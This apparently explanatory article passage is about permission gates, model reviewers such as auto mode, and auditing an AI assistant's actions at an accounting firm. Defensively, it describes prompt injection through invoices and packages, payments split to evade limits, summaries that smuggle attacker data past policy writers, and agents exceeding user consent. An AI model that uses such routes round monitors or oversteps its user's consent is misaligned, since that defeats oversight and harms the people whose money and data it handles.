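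The person might do even worse if she actually reviewed only the requests that the model let through. The more dangerous requests the model removes, the rarer they become in her queue and the harder her job gets. If, again, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model removes 89% of the dangerous ones and lets everything else through, only about one in 9,000 of the requests she sees will be dangerous.

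#### How the rate changed during a session

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed the same.

The drop is probably at least partly due to fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, or whether the testers who saw more than 50 prompts were otherwise like the rest. People who click quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and read less throughout.

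People approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain that, but habits from earlier work, an expectation that prompts are harmless, or a prompt that was hard to interpret might.

#### How far to trust it

The vendor ran this study itself, and the article doesn't list the commands or show how the prompts looked. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Someone watching an agent work on her employer's accounts would presumably be more careful, though we can't tell from the study how much more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

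Even if people working on their own projects stopped dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would stop 41% of them, still less than half the share the model stopped.

Willison, who has criticized AI vendors' security claims before, wrote about the study the next day and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly doesn't produce safe behavior. He also noted that auto mode had let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. No outside group appears to have repeated the tester study.

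### What fewer requests would achieve

The two rates allow a rough estimate for the accounting firm. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 of the day and 5% after that, and that a dangerous request is equally likely to come at any point. With 120 requests, her average is

(50 × 17% + 70 × 5%) / 120 = 10%.

With 20 requests, it is 17%. The exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously, because the real decline is probably gradual and reading payment requests as a bookkeeper is different from reading shell commands as a tester. They still give a rough idea of the improvement. Labels and pattern rules removed five-sixths of the firm's requests, but on these figures the bookkeepers would still approve about five of every six dangerous ones that remained.

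Reducing the volume is necessary, but it doesn't make a person reliable at detecting bad requests. Its main benefits are that the flows the rules release now have limits that hold whether or not anybody is paying attention, and that the bookkeepers have more time for the other requests. The 90 minutes that 120 requests would have taken allow four and a half minutes for each of 20, enough to look up an order or phone a supplier now and then.

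Twenty may not be a small number. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of research on drug alerts, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on nurses' self-assessments and compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

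It also matters which requests are removed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. The best approval policy depended on how strong they assumed the fatigue to be, and they conclude only that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones are those that matter. In another test, an attacker split a payment into pieces too small to need approval. This worked every time when the gate had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. An owner who removes a request should therefore replace it with a limit, such as the firm's €1,000 a day.

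### Changing what the reviewer does

Several other remedies try to improve the person's attention or to use it better. Most have little direct evidence behind them.

**Plan approval** replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Besides the 39% rejection rate, some evidence suggests that people want to be asked at sensible points. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. Neither the rejection rate nor the experiment shows that people catch more harmful actions this way.

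**Varied warnings** are meant to stop people from responding automatically. They rest on the assumption that people pay less attention to a warning once it looks familiar, but the new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed didn't lose their effect over time. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, cautions that only longer trials can establish whether people keep noticing useful warnings once the tool is no longer new. It recommends prioritizing serious concerns and cutting redundant warnings. Shuffling the buttons every week will mostly annoy people and cause mistakes. It is better for a request to look different when something about it is different. For example, the gate can put the unknown Marlow Paper account in the request's title.

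The review of drug alerts lists three related methods that hospitals have tried: sorting alerts by severity, making doctors justify overriding a serious one, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each doctor usually responds. Studies at single sites have found each method feasible. The last would be a poor choice for a gate, because a bookkeeper who ignores requests would receive fewer of them. Asking for a reason is more promising where there are few requests. For example, the firm could require the bookkeeper to enter whom she phoned and at what number before she approves a new payee. This would keep her from approving the payee by reflex, although she could still invent an answer.

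**Planted test requests** would apply the method of Anthropic's study to everyday work. Anthropic used a planted command to measure attention and didn't test whether repeated planting improves it. It might, because one planted request a day would raise the share of bad requests at the firm from one in 1,000 to one in 21. The gate must stop a planted request from taking effect if someone approves it, and should tell the person right afterwards that it was a test. Staff might start to assume that every suspicious request is a test, refuse it and forget it, so that nobody warns Marlow Paper about a thief using its name.

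Planting requests is slow, even if the aim is only to measure how many the bookkeepers catch. If they refuse 30 of 60 planted requests, their true catch rate is probably between 37% and 63%. Planting 60 requests takes 12 weeks at one per working day and more than a year at one per week.

**Rotation** can be assessed only by calculation. If three people split 120 requests a day equally, each would answer 40 and stay below the fiftieth, so on the same rough figures the office would catch 17% of dangerous requests instead of 10%. This assumes that the catch rate depends on how many requests a person has answered that day, and a firm with only 20 requests a day would gain nothing. A colleague who takes over the queue also may not know what the assistant is working on, which would make her less likely to notice a payment that doesn't belong.

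**Outright denial** keeps a request from ever reaching the reviewer. If no one at the firm ever has a good reason to mail out the bank password, asking a reviewer to approve it can only waste attention or lead to a mistaken approval. A deny rule in code blocks the request as reliably at the end of a long day as at the start, but like any rule, it covers only what it matches. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use their settings to deny the most dangerous commands even though a model reviews the rest.

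### The case for a model reviewer

The remaining remedy is to have a model review actions before a person does, or instead of her. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a version in which a small model checked each pending action, approved the routine ones (about 90%), and sent anything sensitive to a human over Slack. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed products as of April 2026, thought this kind of screening by risk was the only remedy that could offer both few interruptions and strong security, and the only one no product had adopted. The claim about adoption was already out of date, since auto mode works in much the same way.

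Auto mode lets some actions through without consulting the model, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. The model judges the others in two stages. A fast filter flags any action that might need blocking, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow an action it should block, or the content the agent has read, which might contain an attack. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

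The strongest argument for using a model to review requests is how people handle them in practice. A model's reviews don't become rushed at the end of the day, and in the tester study its fiftieth decision was as good as its first. For the many users who had turned off permission checks altogether, any competent reviewer is an improvement.

Anthropic offers further evidence, some of it weaker than it looks:

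- In sessions that its safety systems had flagged during May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.
- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of this test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen.
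- Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer at all, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model.

According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Gusto, a payroll company and one of the customers, found that auto mode denied an action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the reviewer is effective, but the figure doesn't show whether the blocked actions were harmful.

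### The case against relying on it

The model's catch rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. Anthropic's March figures came from 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its user's wishes. The model missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

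Vague requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or risks were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the model never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder tasks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, who might have done no better. Still, an owner can't assume that the 89% figure applies to her own office.

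Attackers can also exploit what the model can't see. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the command looks like ordinary setup work.

The Marlow Paper invoice poses the same problem for the accounting firm. A reviewer built like auto mode would receive Ann's instruction to pay today's supplier invoices and a call that pays €186.40 to an account. It would not receive the email with the extra hyphen in its address. The payment fits the instruction, and the reviewer could not detect that the account was new unless somebody gave it the payee register. The gate catches the new account by comparing two account numbers, and a rule like this is also easier to audit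 than a model.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. Some of its customers keep manual review for certain actions. An engineer at Gusto switches auto mode off when working on live systems and checks each call by hand. At Garner Health, a health technology company, the platform manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These exceptions make sense only if people review the calls far better than the testers did, which is more likely with a few important calls than with hundreds of ordinary ones.

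Auto mode nevertheless became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, it has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283 for people who work in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

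This extends the model reviewer to people who don't work with code, and to tasks such as mail and calendars, but the evidence doesn't cover these uses. Anthropic notes that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code, where restoring an earlier saved version can often repair a bad edit. A message sent to the wrong client can't be repaired that way.

### Using both at the accounting firm

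The firm can use the model without letting it release anything. Deny rules, labels and pattern rules settle most flows first. The model then checks the 20 that remain and may mark one as suspicious or refuse it, but a bookkeeper has to approve whatever goes out. If the model is wrong about a harmless payment, someone loses a few minutes. If it misses a bad one, the firm is no worse off than it would be without the model, provided the bookkeepers don't check less carefully because the model has already looked. Wu and colleagues cite older research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, so the approval request shouldn't display a reassuring "no problems found".

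A small queue also allows a more cautious setting. On Anthropic's March tests, the fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the agent's real mistakes and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together missed 17% and flagged 0.4%. A developer whose agent makes hundreds of calls needs the lower false-alarm rate. With the firm's 20 requests a day, the 8.5% rate would mean fewer than two false alarms daily. These rates are for coding and may be quite different for invoices, so the owner would need to measure them on her own requests.

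The bookkeeper is still useful in this arrangement despite the six commands that the testers added, because they had only a prompt to look at. She can learn things the model can't by phoning the supplier, asking Ann what she meant, or finding the order in the filing cabinet. The firm gets more from her by giving her time for such checks on four or five requests a day than by asking her to look harder at all 20.

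## How to audit the gate

On an ordinary day, the accounting firm's gate releases 100 of the assistant's 120 flows without showing them to anyone. If a label is wrong or a rule allows more than the owner intended, the flows released by mistake never appear in the approval queue. Someone therefore has to examine the gate itself, preferably someone who didn't write its rules.

### Three tests of the gate itself

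An auditor can test a gate against each of the three requirements for the reference monitor, the military design that gates follow. Every access had to go through the monitor, no program could tamper with it, and it had to be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

To check that every outside action goes through the gate, an auditor can switch the gate off and give the assistant an ordinary day's work. No outside action should succeed. If a payment still goes through, the assistant has another route, perhaps an old bank login in a settings file. Only the gate should hold the passwords to outside services, so that the assistant can't use those services on its own.

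Jing measured how much enforcing the gate's decisions matters by running 65 test programs on a Linux machine. When nothing checked actions against the gate, 25 of the programs did something it would have denied. When the software that ran the programs blocked whatever the gate denied, none did, and all eight harmless programs still ran. When Jing gave the gate's policy to AppArmor, a control that comes with Linux, it let through 8 of the 25 forbidden effects.

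For the second requirement, the auditor acts as the assistant and tries to change the rules, the labels, the payee register and the log. The register needs as much protection as the rules, because adding an account to it widens the payment rule even though the rule's text stays the same.

Jing's own log failed this test. It was in a folder that the test programs could write to, and one of them emptied it while another added a forged entry. In a run without the gate, 47 entries disappeared. The logging software found no log, started a new one and carried on. A separate check for side effects didn't cover that folder, so it recorded no side effects for the program.

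The third requirement calls for a list of everything the auditor has to trust. Bhattarai and Vu name five parts: the code that reads proposed actions, the policy engine, the labels and flow checks, the adapters that make the real calls, and the log. Jing's gate consists of seven files. He computes one fingerprint from all seven and reports it with his results, so readers can tell which version produced them. In 1972, an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was considered far too big to examine.

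She should also send the gate requests that it can't parse. A badly formed command once left Jing's gate with an empty list of targets, and the gate allowed the command because the list contained nothing to reject. It now refuses commands that it can't parse.

### What a decision record holds

To check past decisions, the auditor needs rules she can read, every earlier version of those rules, the name of whoever made each change, and records detailed enough to work out each decision again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should capture, including the task behind a call, its arguments and results, the matching rule, any approval, and links from each action to the data that led to it. The links take the most resources to record and search, but the auditor needs them to trace a bad payment to the email that caused it.

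On 3 September, before the invoice with the new account number arrived, the firm's gate released an ordinary payment to Marlow Paper. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4417, 3 September, 09:41:07 | Notice missing records |
| Task | Ann, 08:32: "Pay today's supplier invoices" | Compare the payment with what a person asked for |
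| Call in standard form | `bank.pay_invoice`, account 40118 22071, €172.10, invoice MP-2207 | Find the same payment on the bank statement |
| Source and label | Invoice MP-2207, office mail, untrusted | Open the content that influenced the payment |
| Facts looked up | Register version 88: account belongs to Marlow Paper. Paid in the last 24 hours: €412.00 | Repeat the checks |
| Versions | Rules 31, labels 12, gate program 5.2 | Load the same rules and code |
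| Answer and reason | Allow, under the payment rule | See what settled the request |
| Person | None | For an approval: who decided, what the screen showed, and how long it took |
| Previous hash | a41c | Detect later changes |

The result is missing because the bank hasn't answered yet. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents a gate for coding agents that writes two records for each action. The gate writes the first before the action runs, and if that write fails, the action doesn't run. The second record gives the result. If the second write fails, the gate reports the failure but can't undo the action. At the firm, an auditor who found a first record without a second would know to ask the bank what happened.

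The reason field has to distinguish a decision from a failure. In the study *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), software asked models to sort cases and filled in the last option on the list when it couldn't read a model's answer. The saved records don't show which answers came from a model and which from the software. The software also rewrote some logs with empty lists of tool results, so nobody could check later whether the evidence supported the answers. When the firm's gate returns "ask", its record should show whether a rule required a person, no rule matched, or the register failed to respond.

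A complete log is also a second copy of the firm's private data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to erase old contents without breaking the log. The gate encrypts the private contents and stores them separately from the facts of the decision. After the retention period, it clears the contents, keeps the row, and adds a record of the erasure. A digest of the contents remains, which is safe for a long document but not for an account number. Someone could compute the digest of every ten-digit number and find the one that matches, so digests of short values need a secret key.

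### How chained hashes expose a change

A hash is a digest that changes completely if anyone alters the text behind it. In aiAuthZ, each record's hash depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contentsₙ),

where n is the record's number and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Here are three of the firm's records, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the real 64:

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
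|---|---|---|---|
| 4416 | Statement to the joinery business: allow | 39d2 | a41c |
| 4417 | €172.10 to Marlow Paper: allow | a41c | 7be0 |
| 4418 | Result of 4417: the bank accepted | 7be0 | d95f |

Suppose an employee later changes the amount in record 4417 to €72.10. When the auditor recomputes the record's hash, she gets c208 instead of 7be0. If he also replaces the stored hash with c208, record 4418 still contains 7be0 as its previous hash, so the break moves down one row. He can then rewrite record 4418, which changes its hash to 1e6b. The three records now agree with one another, and only someone who kept the old final hash, d95f, can tell that anything has changed. Deleting record 4418 also leaves a chain without a break.

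The gate should therefore copy its latest hash to a place where nobody at the firm can overwrite it. If it does this every evening, a thief can still rewrite that day's records but not those from earlier days. The gate in *Names Are Not Objects* also signs each record, so someone who can edit the file can't produce valid replacements without the signing key. Signing doesn't stop a person who controls the gate, because that person has the key.

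A chain reveals changes to records after the gate wrote them, but it doesn't reveal actions the gate never recorded or records that were false from the start. If the assistant paid someone through a forgotten bank login, the payment has no record and the chain still verifies. A power failure can also lose the newest records if the gate hasn't forced them onto the disk. *Names Are Not Objects* left this precaution off when measuring speed.

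### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, the auditor gives the gate the recorded call with the rules and facts of that moment, and compares the new answer with the old one. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, a paper from the company that develops the gate of that name, writes a decision as

d = Eval(A, P, S),

where A is the action in standard form, P the policy and S the state of the system. If the same three inputs give a different answer, the records are incomplete, someone has changed something, or the gate isn't deterministic. In Fatmi's example, a request to send an email goes to a person again under the original policy and state. With a stricter policy, the gate denies it. Replaying a month of real requests under a proposed rule change thus shows which answers would differ before the owner accepts it.

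Fatmi's sample record contains only a hash of the state. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of the payee register is the right one, but it can't recreate the register, so the firm has to keep the old versions. An auditor also can't replay a decision made by a person, such as a bookkeeper. The auditor can only take the recorded answer as given and check that the right person received the right request.

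Using the same program for the replay also repeats its bugs. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) avoids this with a second checker that doesn't use the first one's decision code and reconstructs the decisions from the records, the starting state and the definitions of the operations. For the firm's payment rule, a spreadsheet could look up each account in the saved register, compare the amount with €200 and add up the payments from the previous 24 hours. Any mismatch with the gate's decisions means that either the spreadsheet or the gate is wrong. A match shows only that the gate followed its rules, which may still be bad.

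### Checking every possible request

Tests and replays cover particular requests. Some policy languages let software answer questions about all possible requests at once. One is Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Software translates Cedar rules into logical conditions, and a solver searches for a request that meets them. The firm's payment rule might look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
permit (
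  principal == Agent::"bookkeeping",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource in Register::"payees"
) when {
  context.amount_cents <= 20000 &&
  context.paid_24h_cents + context.amount_cents <= 100000
};
```

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". The firm's gate would turn a denial into "ask" unless the denial came from a rule that forbids the action.

The owner can now ask whether any request could pay an account outside the register. The solver finds none, and this result covers requests that nobody thought to test. Then she asks whether the rule could release a payment of zero or less. It could, because −€50 is below both limits. If the gate then added −€50 to the day's total, it could also release another €50 of real payments that day. None of her tests included a negative amount. Adding `context.amount_cents > 0` to the rule stops it from releasing such payments.

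Cedar Analysis, AWS's tool for such questions, can also compare two sets of rules. It reports, for example, that they allow the same requests or that the new set is more permissive. The two sets should allow the same requests if the owner has only tidied up her rules, and the new set should be more permissive if she has added the rule for Oakley Clean. If she meant to tighten a limit and the tool reports that the new set is more permissive, she has made a mistake. According to AWS, for every violation that the tool reports, at least one request would actually cause it.

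The comparison covers the rules but not the facts they depend on, so it won't show that someone has added a thief's account to the register. The analysis also has to translate the rules correctly. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) warns that subtle mistakes in the translation can silently make the results wrong, and that testing alone often misses them. Cedar's developers therefore write a formal proof of correctness for each new analysis. A firm with a dozen rules can probably do without such tools if somebody reads the rules carefully, though the negative payment shows how easily a reader can miss something in a short rule.

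### The audit in order

Suppose the audit covers 20 working days. In that time the gate released 1,200 statements, 500 lookups and 300 payments automatically, and people decided 400 requests.

1. **Compare the gate's records with the outside services' own logs.** This comes first because the later steps rely on the gate's records. She matches the bank statement, the mail provider's list of sent messages and the office router's list of web addresses with the log, entry by entry. If the bank shows 394 payments and the gate recorded 393, one payment bypassed the gate. Fatmi calls the share of actions that pass the gate its coverage, which here is 99.7%. That sounds good, but the missing payment could be a theft. It could also be a bookkeeper using the bank's website, so she has to find out which.

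2. **Read the broadest rules.** She sorts them by the worst release each one permits, not by how often the firm uses them, since an unused rule can be the most dangerous. She also reads the default labels and any setting that lets a call skip the gate. If nobody can explain a rule, the owner should remove it and let those requests go to a person.

3. **Replay a sample of the automatic releases.** For each one, she also opens the original invoice or client file and decides whether the owner would have wanted the release. Replay catches a gate that broke its rules, and the documents can reveal a rule or a label that was wrong.

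4. **Inspect the approvals people gave by hand.** She checks every new payee and a sample of the rest. Looking at the same screen again adds little, because people miss so much on such screens. She should compare the approval with the order or with the note of a phone call. She also follows up refusals, to see whether the assistant did the same thing another way.

5. **Try flows that must fail.** Using test accounts, she tries to mail out a fake bank password, pay an unregistered account, and make a payment while the register is disconnected. She also includes some flows that must succeed. Jing found that a gate which refuses everything would pass a test made up entirely of bad requests. Bhattarai and Vu recommend turning each weakness found this way into a permanent test.

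#### How many releases to sample

At 100 automatic releases a day, the gate makes 2,000 in 20 days. The auditor draws 300 of them at random, after the period has ended, so that nobody knows in advance which ones she will check. If a share p of releases is wrong, the chance that she sees no error is about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the releases were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An auditor who finds none can therefore put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of n without errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3/n.

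Even if she finds no errors in the 300, up to 18 of the 2,000 releases (0.9%) could be wrong. If she finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and she should look for other errors with the same cause before sampling more releases.

Only about 45 of the 300 sampled releases would be payments, and if all 45 were clean, she could conclude only that the error rate for payments is below about 6%. Because payments can do the most damage, she should check all 300 payments, mostly with the spreadsheet, and take her sample from the other 1,700 releases.

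Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single theft, because a sample of 300 has only a 15% chance of including any particular release. The bank comparison and the daily limit protect against one much better.

### Is deterministic enforcement enough?

The audit assumes that a gate in code is worth having. Bhattarai and Vu argue that only deterministic enforcement outside the model can guarantee authorization security, which they define as never carrying out an action that the policy forbids. They also argue that such enforcement is sufficient if the gate is correctly built and every action passes through it. This second claim follows almost directly from its conditions, so the hard part in practice is making sure that they hold.

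Jing offers some evidence that models are less consistent than code. He sent three models the same 99 cases, then reworded the cases for another operating system and sent them again. Each model's majority answer changed in five to nine cases. The comparison favors the gate, because he had picked cases that the gate denied in both versions. He also reached the models through an outside service and couldn't verify which models answered.

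Wang and colleagues raise a different difficulty with their example of the temporary files. Many security decisions depend on meaning and on facts that the user's request leaves out, and even a perfect model can't recover facts that nobody gave it. They cite an experiment in which agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74% better at their tasks, and a system in which a model wrote the security rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones.

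This doesn't refute Bhattarai and Vu, who claim only that a gate enforces its policy, not that the policy matches what the owner wants. Wang and colleagues also prefer explicit rules where a user can state them, because code can check those exactly. Both arguments support enforcing decisions in code, but they don't solve the harder problem of deciding what the code should enforce.

Bhattarai and Vu admit that gates are difficult to design, and they propose conservative policies with explicit exceptions. They suggest that a gate should block fewer than 5% of harmless actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but these are targets, not results. A conservative policy also sends more requests to people, who often approve ones they should refuse.

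The case for deterministic rules is strongest where the owner can write down exactly what she forbids. Code can keep the bank password inside the firm and stop payments to unregistered accounts, but it can't determine whether a letter to a client reveals something embarrassing about his business partner. For such letters, the gate can only guarantee that a person decides whether each one goes out.

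### Where a model still gets in

Even when a gate decides without a model, the facts it uses can come from a model or from somebody's guess. ConLeash, for example, uses a language model to describe each call, and then code compares the description with the rules.

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a gate that compares each tool's impact (0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting) with a ceiling set by whoever started the task. The model can't change the ceiling, but the gate relies on the tool's author to set the impact correctly. If that author marks a tool that deletes files as 0, it can run in a task limited to reading, provided the user has access to the tool and the files. The impact can also depend on the call's arguments, which the model writes, so the author's code has to recognize every argument that makes the tool more dangerous.

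Stanley and colleagues face the same problem with GAAP, whose notes on each outside service also record which results are public. They wrote notes for ten MCP servers and hope volunteers will build a public library of them. If a note wrongly describes private results as public, GAAP stops protecting those results for everyone who imports the note.

Compaction, in which the agent's software shortens a long conversation, is a less obvious way for text the user didn't write to reach the gate. Some gates have a model read the user's request and write a policy for the task, which code then enforces. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction affects this policy. In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted a model-written summary as if it were a message from the user. A gate that reads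 the latest user message then treats the summary as the user's own words.

In one test, a user had named the account for his rent, and an attacker's notice presented a different account as ordinary information. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account. Policies written from a leading model's summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The summarizing models usually flagged hostile instructions but rarely flagged a false account number. Fei and colleagues prove that no gate that sees only text can do much better, because it must treat an attacker's record the same way as a genuine one that looks identical.

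Their remedy is to authenticate each user message on arrival and pass it unchanged to the policy writer, while the agent still works from the summary. When they reran 40 attacks with this protection, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. The accounting firm should do the same with the task in its decision records. If a record quotes Ann, the words must come from her original message, and the auditor can compare a few of these quotations with the stored conversation.

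#### What a gate cannot know

Even with accurate descriptions, a gate knows only the part of the world that its builder included. Jing's gate judges commands by the files they affect. His measurements show several things that it can't take into account:

- It doesn't see effects that involve no files, such as a request to a website.
- It judges consecutive commands separately. If one command changes where the computer looks for programs, the gate doesn't use that when the next command names a program.
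- It can recognize a renamed copy of a program by its contents, but it can't decide whether to allow the program unless somebody maintains a list.

The gate made up for some of this by sending every action without a file target to a person. When Jing relaxed that rule for commands that only print text, a command to delete a whole folder changed from "ask" to "allow". A stray space had kept the gate from finding the folder's name. The cautious rule had hidden this weakness, and he had to add another check before he could relax it safely. The owner of a gate should therefore rerun all her old tests whenever she loosens a rule, including those that seem unrelated.

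Rules can also have a different effect on a new system. Jing ran 216 commands from an earlier Windows study through the Linux gate and expected it to wrongly allow none of them, but it wrongly allowed 30. Twenty of these errors came from how he had converted the test cases. The other ten occurred because Windows had protected certain files by name, while the Linux gate protects them by location. An accounting firm that changes banks or mail providers could have the same problem, so it should repeat the audit afterward.

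The firm's gate can also miss bad payments. It can check that an account is in the register, but not whether a thief took control of it this morning. An invoice may have the right account and a normal amount, and still be for paper that never arrived. Only someone who knows about the takeover or the missing delivery can catch these payments, and the daily limit caps the loss if nobody does.

### Legal duties in the European Union

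The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components of certain products. An assistant that pays invoices and sends statements is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it could if the firm also used it to rank job applicants.

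The Act places these duties on providers and deployers. A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider must also design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions the danger of relying too much on the system's output. A deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

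A gate with an approval queue could help a company meet these duties, though the Act doesn't require a chain of hashes or a person's approval for every action. A bookkeeper who approves everything without reading it would hardly be providing effective oversight.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The EU's data protection law already applies to the firm's decision records, which contain clients' names and payments, so the owner needs to set a date for erasing the records' contents.
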